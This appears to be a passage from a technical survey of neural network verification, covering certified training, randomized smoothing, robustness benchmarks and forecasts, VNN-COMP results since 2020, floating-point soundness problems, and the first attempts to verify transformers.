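Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and for one image it gives the correct label a score of 3.5 and the wrong one a score of 2. The loss is about 0.20. Suppose a verifier also shows that, under any small change to the image, the correct score stays between 2 and 5 and the wrong score between 1 and 3. Certified training computes the loss from the worst combination, 2 for the correct label and 3 for the wrong one, which gives about 1.31. Reducing this loss pushes the two ranges apart. Once the lowest correct score is above the highest wrong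 score, the network is provably robust around that image.

In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter presented a method of this kind, which relaxes each undecided ReLU to its triangle. Finding the worst output the triangles allow normally requires solving a linear program. Wong and Kolter instead used the dual problem, in which any valid candidate gives a guaranteed bound, and calculated a good candidate with one backward pass through the network. They trained a digit classifier that provably made errors on fewer than 5.8% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

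Christiano described another way to understand this, in which an attacker gets extra powers. A real attacker can choose only the input, but a relaxed attacker can also choose each ReLU's output from anywhere in its triangle. If the relaxed attacker cannot make the network violate the property, no real attacker can. Training against the relaxed attacker produces networks on which its extra powers do not help much.

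Also in 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind showed that plain interval arithmetic was enough to train verifiable networks. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), takes about as much computation as running the network twice, while Wong and Kolter's method requires a separate calculation for the bounds on every undecided ReLU.

Interval bounds had looked useless because they are so loose on ordinary networks, but training can change the network until they are tight. Give the small network from the previous section an adjustable weight b:

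y = ReLU(x1 + b·x2) + ReLU(x1 − b·x2)

With both inputs between −1 and 1, and b between 0 and 1, the true maximum of y is always 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 + 2b. At b = 1 the bound is 4, so it cannot prove y ≤ 3. If training lowers b to 0.5, the bound drops to 3 and the proof succeeds.

But this changes what the network computes. For x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the output falls from 1 to 0.5. At b = 0 the interval bound is exact, but the output no longer depends on x2. If the task depends on x2, the change that makes the network easier to verify also makes it perform worse.

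Researchers usually introduce the requirement gradually, because at first the intervals are too wide to guide the training. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical schedule for a classifier of small photographs. Training takes 200 passes through the data, and the permitted change to each pixel grows steadily from zero to its full size over the first 100 passes.

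### Why loose bounds can train better networks

Researchers next tried training with tighter bounds, as Kohli and colleagues had expected, but this mostly made the results worse. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write that training with tighter relaxations, such as linear ones, has consistently done worse than training with intervals, and they cite two explanations from earlier work.

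The first is that tighter bounds are harder to optimize, since they can jump when the parameters change slightly. For example, suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 0.99. CROWN uses a line with slope 0 to bound the ReLU from below, so the lower bound on the output is 0. If a tiny change to a weight raises the input's upper limit to 1.01, CROWN switches to a slope of 1, and the lower bound drops to −1. Interval arithmetic gives 0 in both cases. Training reduces the loss in small steps based on its slope, so sudden jumps can send it in the wrong direction.

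The second explanation is that interval training makes the intervals tighter, as in the example with b, while training with other bounds does not. A bound's tightness matters only on the finished network, and a bound that starts out loose can become tight during training.

But interval training can go too far. It may shrink the weights so much that the network loses the ability to tell similar images apart. The best recent methods therefore mix the interval bound with an attack. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, builds on one such method that uses the weighted average

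(1 − α) · (the lead under attack) + α · (the guaranteed lead)

The correct label's lead is its score minus a wrong label's score. The method averages the lead under attack with the lowest lead that intervals can guarantee, giving the guaranteed lead a weight of α, between 0 and 1, and the lead under attack the remaining weight. If the correct label leads by 2 under attack but intervals guarantee only −6, then α = 0.25 gives an average of 0. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images found by an attack, and setting it to 1 gives pure interval training.

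The average is not a guaranteed bound, so a low loss does not verify the network. This is not a problem, because a separate verifier checks the network after training. The stronger verifiers of 2020 and 2021 help because branch and bound can prove properties that intervals alone cannot. Tighter bounds turned out to be valuable for this final check, but not during training.

Both 2026 papers also use a teacher, a network with the same design that has already gone through adversarial training. De Palma trains the new network to imitate the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis and colleagues instead alter an image with an adversarial attack and train the new network to give it the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the original. They add an interval bound to keep the new network's robustness provable. In a like-for-like comparison, this method raised certified accuracy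 by up to 5.40 percentage points over imitating the hidden layer. De Palma's new networks could be proved robust far more often than their teachers, but De Palma writes that verifiability comes "at a significant cost in standard performance".

*Veriphi*, a small study by Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), reported contrary results. Interval training gave 78% certified accuracy on handwritten digits but almost none on small color photographs, where adversarial training did best, with 94% certification for small changes to the input. The size of the changes probably explains part of adversarial training's success, because even loose bounds can succeed when the input region is tiny. The near-total failure of interval training on the photographs is harder to reconcile with other groups' results, and may come from how the networks were trained.

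### Networks that change slowly by design

Lipschitz constants offer another route. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic rule. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the correct label's lead m, no change of size up to ε can alter the answer when

m > L·ε

For ordinary networks such as AlexNet, the calculated L is far too large for this to help. But designers can choose units that keep L small however the network is trained.

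In SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, each unit adds a constant to each of its inputs, sorts the absolute values of the results and computes a weighted sum of them. If no input changes by more than ε, no sorted value does either, and because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, neither does the sum. This holds for every layer, so each final score also changes by at most ε. One score's lead over another can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, and a larger lead proves local robustness. The verifier only has to run the network once and compare the scores.

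### Certified accuracy since 2018

The standard hard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and lets every pixel value change by up to 8/255. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels as a race car after each pixel changes by at most 0.0078, or two steps.

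These are some of the main results, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Year | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wong and Kolter's bound, in a larger follow-up study | 29% | 22% |
| 2018 | Interval training (Gowal and colleagues) | 49% | 32% |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP, which combines CROWN and interval bounds | 46% | 33% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 55% | 40% |

Certified accuracy nearly doubled in four years and then stopped improving. In June 2026, Melis and colleagues still listed SortNet as having the highest certified accuracy for changes of this size, although their own method set records on other benchmarks for ReLU networks.

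Networks without proofs are much more accurate. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 100%, and the best accuracy under attack was barely above 70%. A developer who wants proofs at 8/255 has to accept a classifier that gets almost half of the unaltered photographs wrong, and few people would use one like that.

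Most of the gap between 40% and 70% probably comes from the restrictions that make a network possible to verify. Some of it may come from harmful changes to images that the attacks missed, but attacks on this benchmark are strong.

Network size was not the main obstacle. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* applies CROWN-IBP to a ResNet-18, a standard design with about 11 million parameters. Researchers also still use much smaller networks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) includes a CIFAR-10 network that was trained with a certified method and has 416,506 parameters, fewer than the verified models that impressed Leike and colleagues in 2018.

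Leike and colleagues were therefore roughly right that proofs would reach larger networks if training could adapt the networks to the proofs. But they wanted proofs about off switches and side effects, while certified training yields proofs that small changes to an image do not change its label. Christiano's condition about easy properties has held up well. Robustness to a tiny change is easy in his sense, because a good classifier can satisfy it by a wide margin, and networks trained to be provably robust to such changes lose less accuracy. Robustness at 8/255 is much harder, and networks trained to prove it lose a great deal of accuracy. Christiano's worry about specifications has also held up.

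The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has moved from proof toward estimation. ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, make the estimate hard to game, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This approach still trains against a worst-case measure, but no longer requires that measure to be a guaranteed bound.

### Randomized smoothing

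In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found a way to give guarantees for classifiers of full-sized photographs. They did not analyze the network's layers at all. They built a new classifier out of the old one by adding noise:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise in every pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original network on every copy.
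3. Return the label that wins the most votes.

The new classifier is called the smoothed classifier. Strictly, its answer is the label that would win if the number of copies were infinite. Suppose label A would get at least a share pA of the votes, and no other label would get more than pB. Then no change to the image of length less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. If A gets pA and all other labels together get the rest, the formula simplifies to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

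The simpler formula comes from the case where the original network separates A from everything else with a flat boundary. If a share pA of the noisy copies falls on A's side, the image must be σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) away from the boundary. As the image moves straight toward the boundary, fewer copies fall on A's side, but A keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary, where the copies split evenly. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case. With the same pA and a boundary of any other shape, the image can move at least as far before A loses its majority.

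This method works for any network because it only requires running the network. It doesn't need to compute bounds that loosen from layer to layer or split ReLUs into cases. With a ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of length up to 0.5. The original network has to cope well with noise, so researchers normally train it on noisy images.

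The guarantee is probabilistic because pA can only be estimated from a finite number of copies. The usual procedure subtracts a safety margin from the estimate. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* sets σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error, and uses 100 noisy copies to choose the label and another 10,000 to estimate its share. Certifying a length of 0.25 requires pA to be above about 84.1%, which takes roughly 8,530 of the 10,000 votes once the safety margin is included. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the largest length these settings can certify is about 0.8. Ten times as many copies would raise that only to about 0.95.

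A 0.1% error rate allows about ten false certificates on average across 10,000 test images. The guarantee is still stronger than what ordinary testing provides. Only the estimate of pA is uncertain, and if it is right, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, including changes nobody tried.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still give a wrong answer after a tiny change to its input, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version, which runs the network many times for each answer. Because the number of runs is finite, each answer is a statistical estimate.

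The results are not directly comparable with those at 8/255 either, because they use different measures of change. If a change of length 0.25 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, each value changes by only 0.0045, about a seventh of 8/255. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph changes each value by about a third of one brightness step. The same guarantee covers a much larger change if it is confined to a few pixels. De Palma notes that smoothing and Lipschitz bounds both work best with this measure of length.

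In 2019, smoothing brought mathematical robustness guarantees to ImageNet-sized networks, but it did not prove that the networks themselves were robust. It is also not sound in the sense used for verifiers, because a small share of its certificates can be false. Whether it fulfilled the hope that verification would scale therefore depends on the terms of the forecast.

### Forecasts of robustness under attack

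Few people have made numerical forecasts about robustness. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best performance on four benchmarks, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each. One benchmark was accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adversarial attack. Researchers measure this by testing networks rather than proving them robust, so the forecasts aren't directly about verification.

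| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress on the other three benchmarks and overestimated it on robustness, by 3.8 percentage points. The robustness result was within the range they considered plausible, but near its edge. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI was becoming capable faster than it was becoming safe. One year of results on one robustness benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though later results fit it. The 2024 figure from Bartoldson and colleagues, barely above 70%, is about what the forecasters had expected to see two years earlier. Steinhardt's second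 review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), scored only the mathematics and exam forecasts.

Even these results may overstate the networks' robustness, because a better attack can lower the scores. Kohli and colleagues recalled that many models had looked robust against weak attacks and then scored essentially 0% against stronger ones.

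## The largest networks verified, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its results are the best evidence of what verifiers can handle, because every tool runs on the same problems under the same conditions. The parameter counts of verified networks have grown enormously since 2017, but the largest networks mostly appear in problems that let very few inputs vary, so the counts alone can overstate progress.

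### How the competition works

A task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related tasks, such as checking whether one classifier is locally robust on each of 100 images. Tool developers, companies and other researchers propose benchmarks, and the competing teams vote on them. Benchmarks that at least half the teams choose go into the regular track, and the others go into the extended track. Teams have to finalize their tools' settings before the final tasks become public.

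A counterexample earns as many points as a proof. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input to check. For a proof, a tool only has to report that the property holds, so the organizers usually discover a false report only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The share of tasks solved is hard to compare across years because the benchmarks change and their proposers adjust the difficulty to the tools available at the time. Kaulen and colleagues, who reported on the 2025 competition, suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. The winners are easier to track. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) names nnenum as the winner in 2020, and α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025.

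The competition grew from 12 benchmarks in 2022 to 20 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, but the size of its largest network stayed the same. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the image classifier VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, as the largest. VGG-16, which is part of a benchmark from 2022, was still the largest in 2025. No network in the six benchmarks added that year has more than 1.7 million parameters. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) gives the dates of the seventh competition as July 24–25, 2026, in Lisbon.

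### What α,β-CROWN solved in 2025

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 tasks, or 95%. That figure makes the tool look stronger than it is, because 1,080 of the tasks came from a single benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters each. In the extended track it solved 606 of 749, or 81%. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
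|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
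| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |

"Solved" includes counterexamples, which are usually easier to find than proofs. On the last two benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved nearly every instance, all by finding counterexamples. One of these benchmarks, from Collins Aerospace, has more varying inputs than any other in the competition. The column of proofs is therefore a better measure of progress in proof than the number of instances solved.

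The collision-avoidance results are the clearest evidence of progress, because the networks and the ten properties are the same ones Katz and colleagues used in 2017. Reluplex took about ten days on its 171 questions and left five unanswered. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, including those for the property about strong turns, on which Reluplex had timed out. nnenum finished some of the proofs in less than two seconds. The newer tools ran on powerful machines, such as one with 64 processor cores, but hardware is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference.

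### Why the largest network was not the hardest

The VGG-16 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. Each unit in VGG-16's first layer takes input from a patch of three by three pixels, so one pixel can affect only 9 positions in each of 64 filters, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The rest receive the same input as before, so they stay on or off as they were. The affected area widens in later layers, but the verifier starts with a far smaller problem than the number of parameters suggests.

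α,β-CROWN found only one counterexample among the 18 tasks, so some of its proofs probably cover changes to the whole image. The description of the benchmark doesn't give the size of those changes, which matters as much as the number of pixels. And 18 tasks are few. The second-best tool, nnenum, solved 15 of them, and NNV solved one.

In the ViT benchmark, all 3,072 pixel values of a small color photograph can change at once, each by up to 1/255 (one brightness step), so the affected area can't start small. The networks also contain softmax and multiply values together, so fixing every unit as on or off doesn't make them linear. The benchmark's proposers had already made verification easier by shrinking the networks and training them on adversarial examples, but α,β-CROWN still left 75 of the 200 tasks unsettled.

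However, the 62.5% applies only to difficult images, not ordinary ones, because the proposers removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, from the same team, also removed the easiest images but kept a few with known counterexamples.

The MetaRoom benchmark uses an even smaller input region. Its networks recognize objects in a room and have up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 tasks. The tasks cover camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimeter or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which are much smaller than the movements a robot's camera will make in normal use.

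It is also possible to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. The ReluSplitter benchmark does this by turning ReLUs that are always on or always off into undecided ones. A simple case shows how this can work. If z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) is just z, and no case splitting is needed. But in that range

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

and both of the new ReLUs can be on or off. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the ReluSplitter tasks, which come from older benchmarks including collision avoidance. PyRAT, the next best tool, solved 35%.

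Another benchmark consists of networks that encode logic puzzles, similar to the networks used in the proof that verification is NP-complete. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 of its tasks, including puzzles with as many as 100 variables. So these networks are not necessarily hard to verify at this size, although a small transformer can be.

### A claim about 68 million nodes

People can also introduce errors when they repeat reports of the largest verified network. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) write that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can handle up to 68 million "nodes", citing the report on the 2024 competition. In that report, 68 million is the number of parameters, not nodes, in the largest cGAN network. The figure almost certainly comes from there, since it is also the highest parameter count in any benchmark that Marabou entered that year.

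"Node" usually means a unit, and a network normally has far fewer units than parameters. The cGAN tasks also let only five inputs vary, each within a small range. One input sets how far away a car should appear, and four control the rest of the scene. The network generates a picture of the car and estimates the car's distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Marabou's entry in the benchmark does not establish that it solved the tasks with the largest network, so the citation supports a much weaker claim than Sirman and colleagues make.

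Their own work is a good example of a useful proof about a small network. The network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. It has five inputs and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, which comes to about 9,000 parameters, fewer than each collision-avoidance network had in 2017. Sirman and colleagues used Marabou to prove a property of each single dose:

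current concentration + highest concentration the new dose causes by itself ≤ safe limit

They then used Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to show that if every dose has this property, the concentration never exceeds the limit, however many doses the patient receives. The guarantee holds for a simplified model of the body, and they did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. But a doctor would care about the property, and it covers the whole stated range of patients instead of small changes around a few examples.

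### What fills the memory

Large networks are also difficult to verify because of the memory required. When α,β-CROWN bounds an output, it needs to keep three kinds of numbers on the GPU. The first are the network's weights. The second are the coefficients of the linear bounds that it traces back from layer to layer. The third are the adjustable slopes of the lines under the undecided ReLUs. α,β-CROWN can choose a different slope for each quantity it is bounding and for each case in the search, so the number of slopes grows quickly:

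number of slopes = ReLUs × quantities being bounded × cases in the batch

With 1,000 undecided ReLUs, 100 quantities and 1,000 cases, there are 100 million slopes, which take 400 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. The weights of such a network might take only a few megabytes.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting the work between two GPUs, both standard in training large models. In one of them, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds half of the weights and coefficients and does half of the work. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, this nearly halved the memory needed on each GPU, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

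That network has more than a billion weights, about eight times as many as VGG-16. But the experiment only measured how much memory the calculation used, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin don't report proving anything about the network, so it would be misleading to call it the largest verified network.

Tensor parallelism also loosens the bounds on deeper networks. To limit communication between GPUs, the program uses interval arithmetic for some layers, which ignores dependencies between values computed from the same inputs. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 units, the bounds on the output were off by as much as 792. They were still sound, but probably too loose to prove anything useful.

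The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before it needs that layer, and discards it afterward. The calculation doesn't change, so the bounds matched those from one GPU bit for bit. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39% rather than by half, because each GPU still needed all the coefficients.

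Neither method solves the problem for a complete search, because splitting the weights between GPUs doesn't reduce the memory the slopes use. The six-layer digit classifier has only about 1.5 megabytes of weights, but its slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier processed 4,096 cases at a time. Splitting the weights between two GPUs increased the memory needed on each from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes. Verifying one of the ViT networks, which has about 0.3 megabytes of weights, took 1,020 megabytes on each GPU.

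Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to split the slopes. That seems right, and nothing in their results suggests it is impossible. A verifier can also save memory by processing fewer cases at once, but this slows the search. More GPUs would let verifiers handle larger networks, but would not by themselves tighten loose bounds or reduce the number of cases.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

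Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds every result, so the order of additions can change the answer. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the resulting 2 gives 16,777,218. Different processors add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

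Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with a common smooth unit:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, this function never decreases as x increases. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that the function never decreases, though correct for the formula, would therefore be wrong about the program. According to Manino and colleagues, earlier research found numerical differences large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

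Verifying the program that actually runs would solve this problem, but current tools usually fail to do it. Manino and colleagues tested eight of the best general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no usable answer for the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. At present, developers have to choose between tools that can handle large networks but may ignore rounding, and tools that model the arithmetic precisely but fail on most networks.

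The 2025 competition ran into the same problem. The organizers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, which they had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore scored the results twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The number of wrong answers changed a great deal:

| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
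|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance may count a near miss as a violation and unfairly penalize a correct proof. But some reported proofs are wrong. Each of the 50 tasks in the SoundnessBench benchmark has a hidden counterexample that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, yet NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of the tasks and CORA for 18. Both tools received points for these proofs under the exact check. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team designed the benchmark, which makes the result weaker evidence that the tool is sound.

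False proofs can also have causes other than rounding. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou could give unsound results on the vision transformers. Marabou passed part of the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which sometimes reported that no counterexample existed when one should have. Brix and colleagues note that the Marabou team was still looking for a solution.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by widening its bounds slightly, as DeepPoly did in 2019. The developers of PyRAT say that it stays sound under floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT solved 14 of the 18 VGG-16 tasks and 83 of the 200 ViT tasks in 2025, so a verifier can allow for rounding and still work on larger networks. The description of α,β-CROWN doesn't include a claim of floating-point soundness. The competition's organizers hope to eventually require every tool to produce proofs that a separate program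 can check. The Reluplex team already wanted such proofs in 2017.

### Growth since 2017

The number of parameters in the largest network with a proved property grew by a factor of about 10,600, from 13,000 in the collision-avoidance networks of 2017 to 138 million in VGG-16 in 2025. On average, it doubled every seven months. The competition introduced its VGG-16 tasks in 2022 and has not used a larger network since.

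The growth factor depends heavily on the starting point. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, which is 45,000 times as many as a collision-avoidance network but only about 126 times as many as the 107,496 units in a network that Tjeng and colleagues verified in the first years of the field. Their network was trained to be easy to verify and misclassified most images, whereas VGG-16 is a standard classifier that people used.

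A fairer comparison is between networks with the same number of inputs. The collision-avoidance and cGAN networks both have five, and the largest cGAN network has about 5,200 times as many parameters. Even this ratio probably overstates the progress, because the cGAN tasks allow only small changes to the inputs, while some of the collision-avoidance properties cover nearly every situation the aircraft could be in.

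Leading models have grown too. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues attacked a network with about 1 billion parameters, which was among the largest of its time. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1 trillion, a thousand times as many. Many companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, so an open model is the safest basis for comparison.

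By total parameter count, verification has therefore been catching up. The billion-parameter network was about 77,000 times the size of the networks that Reluplex verified, while Kimi K2 is about 7,200 times the size of VGG-16. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it processes, and counting only those would reduce the ratio to about 230.

But these ratios compare different problems. Kimi K2 is a transformer, and the ViT networks are a better guide to how hard transformers are to verify when thousands of inputs vary. Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the larger of those networks, and verifiers still leave many of the ViT tasks unsettled. Storing a trillion weights at four bytes each would also take 4 terabytes, which is more than the combined memory of 80 of the GPUs that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used, and the verifier would need additional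 memory for the slopes.

### The 2023 forecast

The formal-methods researchers Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues made a forecast in 2023 that can be tested against these results. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, they considered it "unlikely" that traditional verification methods could "scale and work with modern neural networks", which they described as having many millions or billions of units. They reasoned that these methods already struggled with ordinary programs of several thousand lines.

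Bensalem and colleagues' forecast has held for networks with billions of units but was too pessimistic for networks with millions, at least if proving any property of a network counts as verifying it. α,β-CROWN proved 17 properties of VGG-16, which has 13.6 million ReLUs. The VGG-16 benchmark was already a year old when they made the forecast.

The comparison with ordinary programs was also a weak argument. Programs contain loops and complicated uses of memory, while a typical image classifier applies a fixed sequence of simple operations. Researchers made progress by designing verifiers for that structure. The poor results that Manino and colleagues found support the forecast if "traditional methods" means general-purpose software verifiers. But Bensalem and colleagues also had in mind constraint solving and abstract interpretation (calculating guaranteed ranges for a program's values),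 and dedicated verifiers rely on both.

They also wrote that methods for proving local robustness were limited either by the number of units or by the number of inputs that could vary. That observation has held up better and fits most of the 2025 results. Two of the benchmarks with the largest networks let five inputs or fewer vary, while the transformers with 3,072 varying inputs have fewer than 80,000 parameters. VGG-16 is a partial exception, depending on how much its tasks allowed the whole image to change.

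The forecast cannot be scored precisely because it gave no date and named no property. It was roughly right about the guarantees its authors cared about, those for systems such as self-driving cars. Nobody has proved that a large network recognizes pedestrians reliably, and even small robustness properties still cannot be proved for many networks with a few million parameters.

Bensalem and colleagues proposed statistical guarantees instead. NNV's developers had added a statistical method for larger networks, and in the 2025 competition NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held. α,β-CROWN proved only 100, but it found counterexamples to 29. At most 171 properties could therefore be true, so at least 19 of those that NNV reported as true were false. NNV probably used its statistical method here, and that method may still have worked as intended. A guarantee that nearly all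 randomly chosen inputs are safe allows for rare failures, which a determined attacker may be able to find.

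## Attempts to prove things about language models, 2020 to 2026

Language models are transformers, and researchers have made much less progress verifying transformers than verifying image classifiers built from ReLUs. By late 2026, they had proved properties of small text classifiers, of individual parts of GPT-2, and of toy transformers with a few thousand parameters. No one seems to have proved a useful property of a whole modern language model.

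### Why transformers are harder to bound

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers combine information from different tokens through attention. An attention head computes a query q for the token it is working on, and a key k and a value v for every token it can look at. The score of token j is the product of the query and that token's key:

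s_j = q · k_j

Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

and the head outputs the average of the values, using these weights.

A ReLU network only multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the keys both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers. The head then multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, which are both uncertain too. Splitting into cases helps less than it does with ReLUs, because a product of two uncertain numbers has no linear pieces.

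For example, suppose q and k are single numbers between 0 and 2. Since neither can exceed 2,

qk ≤ 2q and qk ≤ 2k

Both limits are linear, so bound propagation can use them, but each is loose in places. When q is 2 and k is 0, the product is 0, while the first limit allows 4.

Softmax introduces exponentials and division by an uncertain quantity. Transformers also use layer normalization, which requires another such division because it rescales each token's numbers according to how much they vary.

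Language models' inputs also make verification difficult, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A verifier can prove that small changes to a word's embedding are harmless, but most points near an embedding don't correspond to any word. The proof can instead cover a list of permitted replacements, such as synonyms, but a 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions.

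### The first proofs about transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believed was the first method for verifying transformers. The method extends CROWN's linear bounds to attention, using limits like those above for each product. They trained classifiers with one to three layers to label reviews positive or negative. For each word in a review, they computed a distance its embedding could move in any direction with a guarantee that the label would stay the same.

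The table shows the average guaranteed distance for ten Yelp reviews and the distance to the nearest real word that changed the answer.

| Layers | Interval arithmetic | Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With three layers, the new bounds were about 100 million times better than interval arithmetic. But they got worse with depth, falling from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest damaging word, even though deeper networks were no easier to fool by swapping a word. On a second dataset, of movie reviews, they fell less, from 69% to 29%.

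Shi and colleagues had simplified the networks by removing the division from layer normalization, which tightened the bounds and barely affected accuracy. They wrote that their method could in principle handle any number of layers. But they did not try it on BERT, Google's widely used 2018 language model, because such models were "too challenging to be tightly verified with the current technologies".

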